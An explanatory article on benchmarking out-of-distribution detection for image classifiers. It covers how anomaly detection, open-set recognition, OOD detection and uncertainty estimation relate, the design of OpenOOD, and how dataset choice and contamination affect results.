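# Benchmarking out-of-distribution detection together with anomaly detection, open-set recognition and model uncertainty

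## The four problems and how they relate

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing when an input to a machine-learning model differs from its training data. It is needed because an ordinary classifier, given a photograph of something outside its training classes, still returns one of those classes, often with a high probability. Engineers who put a classifier into a car or a hospital therefore want a second mechanism that flags unfamiliar inputs and passes the decision to a person.

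Several research communities have built such mechanisms, under the names anomaly detection, open-set recognition, out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty estimation. For years they worked mostly apart, each with its own vocabulary and test sets. More recently, researchers have compared methods from all four on common benchmarks, which fix the data and measures so that results are comparable. The main one is OpenOOD, from 2022. Interpreting its results requires knowing what each field set out to detect, and the fields differ more in this than in their methods.

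### One classifier, four awkward inputs

An image classifier with three classes (dogs, cats and cars) might receive four images after deployment. The first is a photo of a car taken through a scratched lens, the second is a photo of a raccoon, and the third is a scanned page of text. The fourth shows a dog, half hidden behind a chair, that many people would mistake for a cat.

A researcher in anomaly detection would want an alarm for the scratched lens, because the picture differs from normal ones. Researchers in open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection would mostly want the classifier to ignore the scratches and answer "car". Their central case is the raccoon, which belongs to none of the three classes. Researchers in all three fields would reject the page of text. They would have no reason to reject the half-hidden dog, since it belongs to a training class, but a researcher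 in model uncertainty would want the classifier to give roughly equal probabilities to dog and cat.

An ordinary network handles all four images in the same way. Its layers reduce the image to a vector of numbers, the features, and its last layer turns the features into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

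The softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and car into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the dog logit rises from 2 to 4, the dog probability rises to 94%, because the softmax uses the exponential function, which grows rapidly. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of classifiers' misplaced confidence to this rapid growth. Given random noise, their handwritten-digit classifier assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. The probabilities also sum to one whatever the image shows, so a classifier shown a raccoon must divide all the probability among dog, cat and car. Bendale (2016) replaced the softmax with a layer called OpenMax, which also estimates the probability that an input comes from an unknown class.

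In-distribution (ID) data are inputs of the kind that made up the training set, here photographs of dogs, cats and cars. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are everything else. Someone has to choose what counts as the same kind, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) make this choice explicit in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* by treating the data as a joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y its label. Covariate shift changes P(X) but not the labels. A car photographed through a scratched lens is still labelled a car, and so is a sketch of one. Semantic shift changes P(Y), as when a raccoon appears among the dogs and cats.

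A change in P(Y) always changes P(X), because a new class brings new-looking pictures, but P(X) can change while P(Y) stays the same. A detector that reacts only to how an image looks can therefore do well on a test of new classes if those classes also look different. The half-hidden dog involves neither shift. Almost any detector should catch the page of text, which combines both. A raccoon photographed with the same camera in the same garden as the dogs is much harder to detect, because it is close to a pure semantic shift.

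### What each field set out to detect

Anomaly detection is the oldest of the fields. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace it to the statistician Frank Grubbs, whose 1969 definition covers observations that "deviate markedly from other members of the sample". As they point out, applying this definition requires choosing a space in which to measure the deviation, a distance measure, and a threshold for how large a distance counts as anomalous. The choice of space matters because two images can be close together pixel by pixel but far apart in a network's features.

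Current anomaly detection defines what is normal and looks for departures from it. The survey by Yang and colleagues gives the example of a "not-hotdog detector", which treats both French and American hot dogs as normal and steaks, rice and cats as anomalies. The setting is usually narrow. For example, an inspection system on a factory line checks one product under one set of lights and isn't expected to handle drawings of it. The survey separates sensory anomalies, which are covariate shifts such as a scratch on a manufactured part or a forged painting, from semantic anomalies, which are objects of another class.

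Novelty detection is nearly the same problem as anomaly detection, but it is used to find samples to learn from, such as an unfamiliar rock in a planetary rover's pictures, rather than fraud or defects to stop. It covers only semantic shift. The training set contains one class in one-class novelty detection and several in the multi-class version, but in both cases the detector only labels samples "known" or "novel".

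In outlier detection, the analyst already has every observation and looks for the few that differ from the majority, for whatever reason, so there is no training stage of the usual sort. In computer vision, it is mainly used to clean datasets, for example to find the pictures that show a kennel among ten thousand downloaded images labelled "dog".

Open-set recognition grew out of object and face recognition. Face recognition researchers had already tested systems with people missing from the gallery and had set a threshold that a match must reach. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave the first formal definition in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They started from the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a plane placed as far as possible from both. The plane divides the feature space into two halves, so anything that falls on the dog side, even a raccoon,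 is classified as a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training set.

To penalize this, they defined open space as the region far from all training data, and open space risk as the share of the positively labelled region that lies there:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) equals 1 where the classifier recognizes the class and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the positive training examples. Open-set recognition means finding the f that minimizes R_O plus a weighted term for errors on the training data. Scheirer and colleagues' solution, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first, so that the region labeled "dog" shrinks from half of the space to a slab. They describe the formula as only one of several ways to express the idea, and it is hard to compute directly. Later work kept the principle that a class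 should cover only the space near its examples.

They also proposed a number for how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

A system trained to identify six digits and tested on all ten has an openness of about 13%. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, found that the openness formula gives a negative value for 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes. They replaced the number of target classes in the denominator with the number of training classes, which gives about 11% for the same example.

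The field's best-known vocabulary came slightly after the 2013 definition of known and unknown classes. Geng and colleagues extended a later open-set classification into four categories, alluding to Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "known knowns". Known known classes have labelled training examples; for the example classifier, they are dogs, cats and cars. Known unknown classes are labelled negatives, such as a folder of street backgrounds marked "none of these". Unknown known classes have no training images but do have side information, such as a written description of a raccoon. Unknown unknown classes have neither. An open-set classifier has to name the known knowns correctly and reject the unknown unknowns.

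OOD detection is the youngest of these fields. It goes back to a 2017 conference paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, and Yang and colleagues date the term to the same year. Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether a classifier will get a test example wrong and whether the example comes from a different distribution than the training data. They answered both questions with the largest softmax probability, which tends to be higher for correctly classified familiar images than for misclassified or unfamiliar ones.

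On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this number was higher for a correctly classified image than for a misclassified one 93% of the time, where chance would give 50%. It was higher for a CIFAR-10 image than for a photograph of an unrelated scene 95% of the time. The absolute values were much less trustworthy, since the scene photographs still received 72% on average. Yang and colleagues later gave the field a definition of OOD detection that includes detecting unrelated images but not detecting the classifier's mistakes on images from the training classes. Under this definition, the detector must find inputs whose labels do not overlap with the training classes, without reducing the classifier's accuracy on those classes.

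Model uncertainty, by contrast, concerns the prediction. One part of it, often called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. The half-hidden dog is an example, since the picture does not contain enough information and more training pictures would not add any. Another part, epistemic uncertainty, comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it.

A single softmax output mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, but several networks can help to separate them. Suppose someone trains ten networks on the same data. If all ten assign 50% to "dog" and 50% to "cat", the image is ambiguous. If five assign 95% to "dog" and the other five assign 95% to "cat", the average is still 50%, but the networks disagree, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. The raccoon might well produce such a split. Some researchers add distributional uncertainty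 as a separate source, for inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data.

A related goal is calibration, which means that the stated probabilities match the rate of success: of all images that receive 80%, about 80% should be classified correctly. This applies only to familiar inputs, so a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on dogs, cats and cars and still assign the raccoon to one of those classes with 95% probability. Yang and colleagues contrast calibration with ODIN, an OOD detection score that divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax. Calibration methods use a similar division with a much smaller constant. ODIN's constant is chosen to widen the gap between ID and OOD inputs, and the result may no longer be meaningful as a probability.

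Open-set researchers have insisted on this difference. Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) write in *Learning and the Unknown* that "uncertain is not unknown", and that unknown inputs need not look uncertain to a learning system. Scheirer and colleagues had made a similar point about classifiers with a reject option, which abstain when two known classes are about equally likely. Such a classifier would abstain on the half-hidden dog but might accept the raccoon. Uncertain and unknown inputs differ by definition, but they overlap a good deal in practice, as the CIFAR-10 figures show, and this overlap is why methods from one field keep turning up in the other.

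### The taxonomy of 2021

By 2021 there were so many names for related problems that even people working in these fields were confused. Yang and colleagues grouped five of the problems (anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, OOD detection and outlier detection) into one framework called generalized OOD detection. The five can be distinguished by four questions.

The problems differ in which kind of shift the detector should find. Sensory anomaly detection looks for covariate shift. Semantic anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and most OOD detection look for semantic shift, while outlier detection looks for either. Most work on covariate shift instead aims for a classifier that still labels a scratched car correctly, and researchers disagree about whether a detector should ever flag such inputs. Yang and colleagues cover both positions by saying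 that OOD detection finds the inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For a medical classifier, these could include every image from an unfamiliar scanner.

The problems also differ in whether the normal data form one class or several. With a single class, an ordinary classifier has nothing to tell apart. Salehi and colleagues explain that a network that learns only to assign the label "normal" can satisfy its training objective by assigning it to everything. They also describe how Deep SVDD, a well-known method that pulls normal examples towards one point, ends up mapping all inputs to that point if it is trained too long. With several labelled classes, the network has to learn to distinguish them, and a detector can then use its logits and features. Merging the classes into one "normal" category discards that information, and Geng and colleagues report that detection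 becomes poor as a result.

The framework also distinguishes problems by whether the system must classify ID inputs as well as detect OOD ones. Multi-class novelty detection and open-set recognition must detect the same unknown classes, but only open-set recognition must also assign each accepted image to a known class. To classify those images, a user of a novelty detector must run a separate classifier.

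The last distinction is whether all the data are available at once. In outlier detection they are, a setting called transductive. The other four problems are inductive, meaning that the developer fixes the detector on training data before the test inputs arrive. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that outlier detection fits their scheme less well than the others, and say they kept it partly because its name adds to the confusion. The following table shows where each problem falls.

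| Problem | Shift to detect | Normal classes | Must classify ID inputs | All data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | Covariate | Treated as one | No | No |
| Semantic anomaly detection, one-class novelty detection | Semantic | One | No | No |
| Multi-class novelty detection | Semantic | Several | No | No |
| Open-set recognition | Semantic | Several | Yes | No |
| OOD detection | Mostly semantic | Several | Yes, except for density-based methods | No |
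| Outlier detection | Either | The majority of the observations | No | Yes |

The boundaries between these problems are not always firm. For example, the survey defines semantic anomaly detection with one normal class, but also allows a multi-class version to match novelty detection. Researchers have since revised the scheme for vision-language models, which relate images to text.

Open-set recognition and OOD detection have almost identical rows in the table. Yang and colleagues say that the two solve the same problem but list three differences. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset, for example training on six digits and treating the other four as unknown, while OOD researchers train on a whole dataset and use other datasets as the unknowns. OOD detection also covers more tasks, including object detection and classifying images with several labels. Finally, open-set researchers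 discourage training on extra outlier images, because their theory requires a bound on the risk in open space.

The last of these is the weakest. Geng and colleagues include labelled background images among their four categories, and their list of open-set methods includes one that trains on such images. Salehi and colleagues observe that the same technique is called "outlier exposure" in one literature and "background modeling" in another. The two fields seem to be separated mostly by habit in how they build tests, and the habit persists. *GHOST* (2025), a method for deep networks, is still presented as open-set recognition.

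Salehi and colleagues published their own unified survey in the same year, and the two surveys share an author, Yixuan Li. Theirs defines the problems more simply. In open-set recognition, a model is trained on K of a dataset's N classes and tested on all N. Novelty detection is the extreme case where K is 1. OOD detection has the same goal but usually takes its unknown inputs from another dataset. Anomaly detection differs because its training data is unfiltered and may already contain some anomalies. The other survey mentions this difference only in passing.

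Salehi and colleagues distinguish anomaly detection by the state of the training data, whereas Yang and colleagues distinguish it by the type of shift and by the detector's treatment of all normal data as a single whole. Contamination is a real problem wherever measurements are noisy. But MVTec-AD, the industrial inspection set that Yang and colleagues call the most popular academic benchmark for anomaly detection, has only defect-free images in its training set, which fits their account better. Salehi and colleagues' simpler map also has no axis for covariate shift, which makes it difficult to explain why a scratch detector and a raccoon detector might need different tests.

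Model uncertainty is not a separate problem in either map because it describes a model and its predictions, whereas each of the five problems in the 2021 taxonomy is defined by a set of inputs to find. A benchmark for one of those problems can be built by labelling every test image as inside or outside the set. Benchmark designers can't label in advance which answers should be uncertain, because the same half-hidden dog may be unclear to one network and clear to a better one. The taxonomy's survey therefore lists Bayesian networks, and approximations of them that need less computation, among the techniques for OOD detection.

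*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats uncertainty in the same way. Of its nine benchmarks, one comes from anomaly detection, four from open-set recognition, four from OOD detection and none from uncertainty estimation. Yet it lists 6 of the 35 methods it implements under model uncertainty and data augmentation. These include deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, and temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant to improve calibration. OpenOOD tests how well these methods separate familiar from unfamiliar images, which is a different task from the one they were designed for.

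## Why a common benchmark was needed, and what OpenOOD contains

For years, researchers who proposed a new detector also chose the datasets to test it on, and they seldom chose the same ones. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) charted the ID and OOD datasets used in more than 100 papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition from leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. The chart shows no consistent pattern in which OOD datasets were tested against each ID dataset. It also marks several papers that used faulty or unrealistic test images.

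The chart is less exact than a count, because Zhang and colleagues do not say how many papers share a setting. They also had an interest in showing that a common benchmark was needed, since they were proposing one. But they published the full list of papers, so others can check the chart.

### Why published results could not be compared

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) showed in *No True State-of-the-Art?* how much results depend on the choice of OOD dataset. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used the largest softmax probability as the detection score. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn ID image gets a higher score than a randomly drawn OOD one. The AUROC was 95% when the OOD images were photographs of house numbers, 87% when they came from CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 other classes), and 74% when they were celebrities' faces.

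A researcher who tested this detector only on house numbers could therefore report a much better result than one who tested it only on faces. When Yang and colleagues introduced OpenOOD, they complained that some papers report results only on the datasets where their method does well.

Zhang and colleagues describe three pitfalls, including inconsistent datasets and confusing terminology. Because open-set recognition and OOD detection go by different names, researchers in each field compared new methods mainly with others from that field, on that field's tests. Open-set researchers chose their tests more consistently, but the tests were small and didn't show whether an open-set method would beat an OOD detector.

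The remaining pitfall is bad practice, especially training or tuning a detector on the OOD data used to test it, which makes the results too optimistic.

Two papers that name the same dataset may have tested on different images. A network for CIFAR-10 takes images 32 pixels wide, so researchers must shrink or crop larger photographs. LSUN, a collection of scenes, circulated in cropped and resized versions at this size. Yang and colleagues list such differences in preprocessing among the obstacles to a fair comparison.

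Other results became impossible to repeat. Researchers who trained detectors on outlier images had often taken the images from Tiny Images, a database that went offline because of ethical concerns. This left several published methods without their training data, as Kirchheim, Filax and Ortmeier point out in *PyTorch-OOD*, a 2022 paper on a software library.

Some tests had also become so easy that a much better detector would score almost the same as an old one. Yang and colleagues mention benchmarks on which scores already exceeded 99%, and see little value in raising a score from 99.2% to 99.4%.

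### Three methods that changed places

A standard procedure would remove most of these obstacles, but it might not produce a stable ranking. Tajwar and colleagues compared three well-known detection scores under identical conditions. One was the largest softmax probability, and another was ODIN, in a simplified form that only divides the logits by 1,000 before the softmax. The third, the Mahalanobis score, uses the features instead of the probabilities:

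S(x) = max_i [ −(h(x) − μ_i)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_i) ]

Here h(x) is the feature vector of image x, and μ_i is the average feature vector of class i. The covariance matrix Σ describes how the training features spread around their class averages. An image scores low if its features are far from every class average, and deviations count more in directions where the training features vary little.

Tajwar and colleagues tested three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number dataset SVHN) against seven OOD datasets. Of the 21 possible pairs, they left out three that match a dataset with itself and two in which the classes overlap heavily. On the remaining 16, ODIN beat the softmax score 14 times, and the Mahalanobis score beat ODIN 12 times.

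No method performed best in every comparison, and swapping the ID and OOD datasets could reverse the ranking. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the Mahalanobis score had the highest AUROC, at 89.7%, followed by the softmax score at 86.7% and ODIN at 85.6%. When the datasets were swapped, the Mahalanobis score came last at 75.3%, behind the softmax score at 78.1% and ODIN at 78.5%.

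The number of training images mattered too. When Tajwar and colleagues kept only a tenth of them, ODIN beat the Mahalanobis score on 13 of the 16 pairs. They attribute this to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images.

Counts of wins can mislead because they give a tiny lead the same weight as a large one. In the six pairs with house numbers as ID data, all three methods differed by only about one percentage point. The swap of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is better evidence, since the gaps there are around three points in each direction.

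Tajwar and colleagues also built two small datasets of points on a plane to show that such reversals need not come from implementation details. In the first, the two known classes form compact clusters, and the OOD points form another cluster further out along the same line. A linear classifier puts its boundary between the known clusters, and its confidence increases with distance from that boundary, so it is highest for the OOD points. The softmax score has an AUROC of 0%, while a score based on distance to the nearest training point reaches 100%.

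In the other dataset, the OOD points lie close to the boundary between the classes, where the classifier's confidence is low. A few stray training points also lie there and cause errors in the distance score, which has an AUROC of 32.5%, compared with 100% for the softmax score.

Tajwar and colleagues concluded that OOD detection, as usually posed, is too broad a problem, and they recommend looking for narrower settings in which methods perform consistently. Zhang and colleagues also found no method that was best on every dataset, but they attribute this partly to inconsistent evaluation of earlier methods. The points on the plane suggest that inconsistent evaluation can explain only a small part of this, because standardizing the procedure would not make either score the better one on both datasets. A common benchmark can show which method works better on which data, but its average scores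 will still depend on the datasets its designers picked.

### The first version of OpenOOD

Yang and colleagues presented OpenOOD at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. It is a set of benchmarks and a codebase for downloading the data, training classifiers and running detectors under common settings. For example, all the methods tested on CIFAR-10 use a ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers.

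The first version has nine benchmarks. One comes from anomaly detection and uses MVTec-AD, an industrial inspection set with 15 categories, 3,629 images for training and validation, and 1,725 for testing. Four come from open-set recognition, and their names give the numbers of known and unknown classes. MNIST-6/4, for example, has six known digits and four unknown ones, and its result is an average over five such splits. The other four come from OOD detection and are named after their ID datasets.

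The table below shows how the nine benchmarks and 35 methods divide among the fields and how much of each field remained in version 1.5.

| Field | Benchmarks in version 1 | Methods in version 1 | Kept in version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | MVTec-AD | 4 | None |
| Open-set recognition | MNIST-6/4, CIFAR-6/4, CIFAR-50/50, TinyImageNet-20/180 | 3 | All 3 methods, no benchmarks |
| OOD detection | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K | 22 | At least 21 methods, all benchmarks except MNIST |
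| Model uncertainty and data augmentation | None | 6 | 2 methods: temperature scaling and PixMix |

An anomaly detector can run on the open-set and OOD benchmarks if it ignores the class labels and treats all the ID images as one normal class. Most OOD methods, however, cannot run on MVTec-AD, because they need a classifier trained on several classes. MVTec-AD has 15 categories, but a detector deals with only one at a time, such as screws.

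Yang and colleagues say they included MVTec-AD mainly to check that their versions of the anomaly methods worked correctly, and to encourage researchers to develop methods that run in all the settings. The benchmark therefore tests how well anomaly detectors handle unfamiliar classes, but not whether OOD detectors can detect defects such as a scratch on a screw.

The obstacle can remain even when two methods compute their scores in similar ways. PatchCore, an anomaly detection method, stores features of normal images and finds those nearest to a new image. KNN, an OOD detection method, also uses the distance to the nearest training features, but it takes its features from a network trained to classify the ID images, so it still depends on class labels.

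OpenOOD includes methods from model uncertainty but no benchmark from that field. The methods include deep ensembles, temperature scaling and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with some of its units switched off at random. The other three (Mixup, CutMix and PixMix) alter or blend the training images, which some researchers had found to improve uncertainty estimates. None of OpenOOD's three main metrics measures calibration, so better calibration from temperature scaling improves the scores only if the change also helps to separate ID from OOD images.

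The grid of 35 methods and nine benchmarks also has many gaps. PatchCore exceeded the 48-hour limit on every benchmark outside its own field, and none of the anomaly methods finished on ImageNet. The results for the open-set benchmarks leave out all the OOD and open-set methods that require special training, including ARPL, an open-set method. Of the three open-set methods, only OpenMax has results on those benchmarks.

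### What changed in version 1.5

The second version, released in June 2023, moved the emphasis to larger images and more classes. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images, compared with 10 classes and 50,000 small images in CIFAR-10. The first version already included ImageNet-1K, but Yang and colleagues lacked the computing power to test methods that require training on it. Zhang and colleagues added some of these methods, as well as classifiers that use a transformer instead of the usual ResNet.

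OpenOOD version 1.5 includes 40 methods, 34 in the main table and six data augmentation methods listed separately. Zhang and colleagues describe their ImageNet-1K results as covering nearly 40 methods, but eight of the 34 in the main table have no result on ImageNet-1K. Three of the eight needed too much computing power, and a fourth would have required substantial changes. The other four train on outlier images, and Zhang and colleagues could not easily find outliers that did not overlap with the test data.

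Zhang and colleagues created ImageNet-200, which contains 200 of ImageNet's classes, for researchers who lack the resources to train on all of ImageNet. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K use the same OOD images, so a researcher can see whether a method still works when the number of classes grows from 200 to 1,000. Two further benchmarks add photographs of known classes with a changed appearance, which a detector should accept. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 bring the total to six. Zhang and colleagues also trained each method three times instead of once, except on ImageNet-1K.

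The project also became narrower. All six benchmarks concern OOD detection in image classification, and the project no longer includes the four anomaly methods, deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout. Zhang and colleagues dropped the open-set practice of splitting a dataset because it leaves too few classes to represent realistic problems. They also left out detectors that model the ID images with a generative network, which had not yet been shown to work on data of ImageNet's size. Anyone comparing anomaly detection, open-set recognition, OOD detection and uncertainty methods within OpenOOD therefore still has to rely on the 2022 results, which come from a single run of each method.

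Version 1.5 also made the benchmark easier to use. The project's website, OpenOOD (2023), has a leaderboard for each of the six benchmarks. A program called the evaluator runs the standard tests on any suitable classifier. In the site's example, the user loads a trained ImageNet network with its image preprocessing, names the ID dataset and a detection method, and starts the whole test with one command. Previously, someone with a new method would have had to collect and prepare the datasets, or adopt the whole OpenOOD codebase.

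### A rival library

Kirchheim and colleagues had many of the same aims when they released PyTorch-OOD, a Python library. They wanted to make experiments easier to reproduce and compare, so they divided the work into three steps that researchers can combine freely: training a network, building a detector on top of it, and testing the detector on one or more datasets. Every detector returns an outlier score, with higher values for stranger inputs, so researchers can swap detectors without changing the rest of the experiment.

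PyTorch-OOD is broader than OpenOOD in some respects. It includes text as well as images, can generate open-set tests by splitting the classes of any dataset, and provides a measure of calibration. PyTorch-OOD's *General Information* acknowledges that researchers have no clear consensus on terminology, and it leaves room for methods from anomaly and novelty detection.

OpenOOD differs from PyTorch-OOD mainly in prescribing which datasets belong together in a test, whereas PyTorch-OOD lets researchers choose from a collection. Kirchheim and colleagues hoped that easy access would encourage researchers to test on more datasets. Their library solves the problem of incompatible code and data preparation, but two researchers who use it can still choose different tests and get results that cannot be compared.

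Zhang and colleagues criticize PyTorch-OOD for having fewer methods than OpenOOD (they counted 19 in May 2023, compared with 40 in OpenOOD) and because some of its test images contain obvious artifacts from resizing. They also object to its use of ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, as OOD data. They argue that a person asked to sort pictures of dogs and cars would not call a painted dog unknown, so a detector should not reject it either.

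The last objection is about what a detector is for, and Kirchheim and colleagues have a reasonable case. They want to find inputs on which a model cannot be expected to predict reliably, and they note that standard networks misclassify most ImageNet-R images. If the classifier calls the painted dog a car, a user may well prefer that the detector reject the image. Zhang and colleagues' position makes more sense for a classifier that can recognize the painting, because rejecting it would discard a correct answer.

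### The state of the project

A benchmark makes results comparable only if researchers adopt it. Zhang and colleagues write that the "chaos" continued after the first version of OpenOOD came out. Their chart does not cover papers from 2025 and 2026, so it does not show whether the leaderboard and the evaluator have since made tests more consistent.

They planned a second major version that would cover object detection, language tasks and semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. In January 2026, the OpenOOD website had no mention of it, and the only news item was still the June 2023 launch. This is weak evidence that the project has stalled, since its maintainers could have updated the code or leaderboards without announcing it there.

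## Choosing the familiar and unfamiliar datasets

To test a detector, a researcher needs a set of ID images and at least one set of OOD images. The researcher can split one dataset by class, as in open-set recognition, such as CIFAR-10 into six known and four unknown classes, or follow the practice in OOD detection and use the whole dataset as ID and other datasets as OOD.

Splitting a dataset gives a nearly pure test of semantic shift. The known and unknown images come from the same collection and went through the same processing, so a detector can't easily separate them by image quality or style. However, splitting leaves fewer classes. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) also point out in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* that every open-set test needs a newly trained model, whereas in OOD detection researchers can test one model on many datasets. Researchers can't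 reuse published classifiers for a split dataset, because those were trained on all the classes.

Using a separate dataset as the unfamiliar data avoids these drawbacks but mixes the two kinds of shift. A detector may score well against house numbers, for example, only because it reacts to their color or background. Separate datasets are not always easier to detect, though. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the softmax score had an AUROC of 91.8% on a split of CIFAR-10. With all of CIFAR-10 as ID data, it reached 93.7% against house numbers but only 90.8% against photographs of scenes. The comparison is rough because the classifier in the split test had fewer classes to learn and was more accurate.

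Zhang and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both approaches in OpenOOD v1.5. They keep the ID dataset whole and always include another dataset from the same source in the OOD data. For CIFAR-10 this is CIFAR-100, since both are subsets of Tiny Images. This method requires a second dataset from the same source, which a hospital or a factory may not have.

### The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K benchmarks

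In version 1.5, the CIFAR-10 benchmark uses the whole training set and 9,000 of the 10,000 test images as ID data. The near-OOD group, meant to resemble the ID data, consists of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contains smaller versions of images from 200 ImageNet classes. The far-OOD group consists of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), patterned surfaces (Textures) and scenes (Places365).

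Some TinyImageNet and Places365 images show CIFAR-10 classes, which would make the test unfair. A photograph that Places365 labels as an airfield may well contain an airplane. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. They also set aside 1,000 TinyImageNet images for tuning, which leaves about 7,800 of the original 10,000.

The number of images that must be removed depends on the ID dataset. For the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues removed 1,207 images from TinyImageNet when the ID dataset was CIFAR-10 and 2,502 when it was CIFAR-100. A classifier with more classes leaves fewer unfamiliar images to test on, so ImageNet-1K is the hardest case.

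The ImageNet-1K benchmark uses 45,000 images from ImageNet's validation set as ID data. Its near-OOD group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images in 980 classes, and NINCO, with 5,879 images. The far-OOD group contains 10,000 plant photographs from the website iNaturalist, the Textures images, and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of about 17,600 photographs. Zhang and colleagues keep a tenth of OpenImage-O for tuning. The headline scores are averages over the datasets in each group, regardless of size, so a single NINCO image affects the near-OOD score about eight times as much as an SSB-hard image.

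SSB-hard is one half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze and others introduced in 2022. They took unfamiliar classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K was drawn. They then used WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree, to measure each class's distance from the known classes, and formed an easy and a hard set based on those distances. Wang and colleagues prefer this benchmark to CIFAR because small datasets without an explicit taxonomy give no clear measure of how far a new class is from the known ones.

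### What near and far mean

Zhang and colleagues judge which datasets are near CIFAR-10 by their content. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet count as near because they also show objects, while digits, textures and scenes differ from CIFAR-10 in both meaning and appearance.

This doesn't work for ImageNet-1K, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost any photograph resembles some of them. Zhang and colleagues instead ran detectors on each dataset and called the difficult ones near-OOD. They then take the often large gap between near-OOD and far-OOD scores as a sign that the two groups differ in difficulty. This reasoning is partly circular, because they formed the groups by difficulty. But the comparison still shows that the difficulty isn't specific to one type of detector, since all 26 methods with results on ImageNet-1K scored lower on the near-OOD group.

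Images whose content differs more from the training data are not always easier to detect. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where the groups are again based on content, the softmax score had an AUROC of 80.3% on near-OOD data but only 77.8% on far-OOD data, which was supposed to be easier.

The near-OOD and far-OOD labels have also changed. For ImageNet-1K, the first version of OpenOOD counted only Textures, MNIST and SVHN as far-OOD, and put iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in near-OOD. Version 1.5 moved those two to far-OOD. The two versions use entirely different images to measure near-OOD detection on ImageNet.

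### How a dataset can mislead

Faulty processing can let a detector identify OOD images without using their content. The resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet, known as LSUN-R and TIN-R, contain artifacts that make this possible. Zhang and colleagues exclude both datasets for this reason, but Wang and colleagues included LSUN-R in their 2024 comparison.

Using a particular model to choose OOD images creates a different problem. ImageNet-O, released in 2021, contains 2,000 images from ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K. To make the test hard, it includes only images to which a ResNet-50 classifier gave a high softmax probability.

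*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) tested 525 classifiers on ImageNet-O. ResNet-50 came last, and many others did quite well. A new score could also look better than the softmax score on ImageNet-O because the images were picked to fool the softmax score. The first version of OpenOOD included ImageNet-O, but version 1.5 does not.

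The most common fault in OOD datasets is that they contain ID objects. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the datasets commonly used with ImageNet-1K, leaving out unclear cases. The table shows some of the results and how OpenOOD uses each dataset for ImageNet-1K.

| Dataset | Images showing an ImageNet-1K class | OpenOOD version 1 | OpenOOD version 1.5 |
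|---|---|---|---|
| Places (50 scene categories) | 59.5% | Not used | Not used |
| Species | 57.0% | Near-OOD (a subset) | Not used |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | Not used | Near-OOD |
| Galil and colleagues' test set | 38.2% | Not used | Not used |
| Textures | 25.6% | Far-OOD | Far-OOD |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | Near-OOD | Not used |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |

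With 400 images, the rates near 50% have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Yang and colleagues describe the ImageNet-O and Species images in the first version of OpenOOD as carefully curated, so the rate for Species may not apply to the subset they used.

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, the class belongs to the ID data. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". In incidental contamination, the class is new but the picture includes a known object, such as a zebra in the Textures class "striped".

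Familiar objects that happen to appear in the unfamiliar images can put the better model at a disadvantage. One example is a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A strong vision transformer recognized the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and was so confident that the detector accepted the image as familiar. The benchmark counted this as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 called the animal a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low enough for the detector to reject the image as unfamiliar, which counted as a success.

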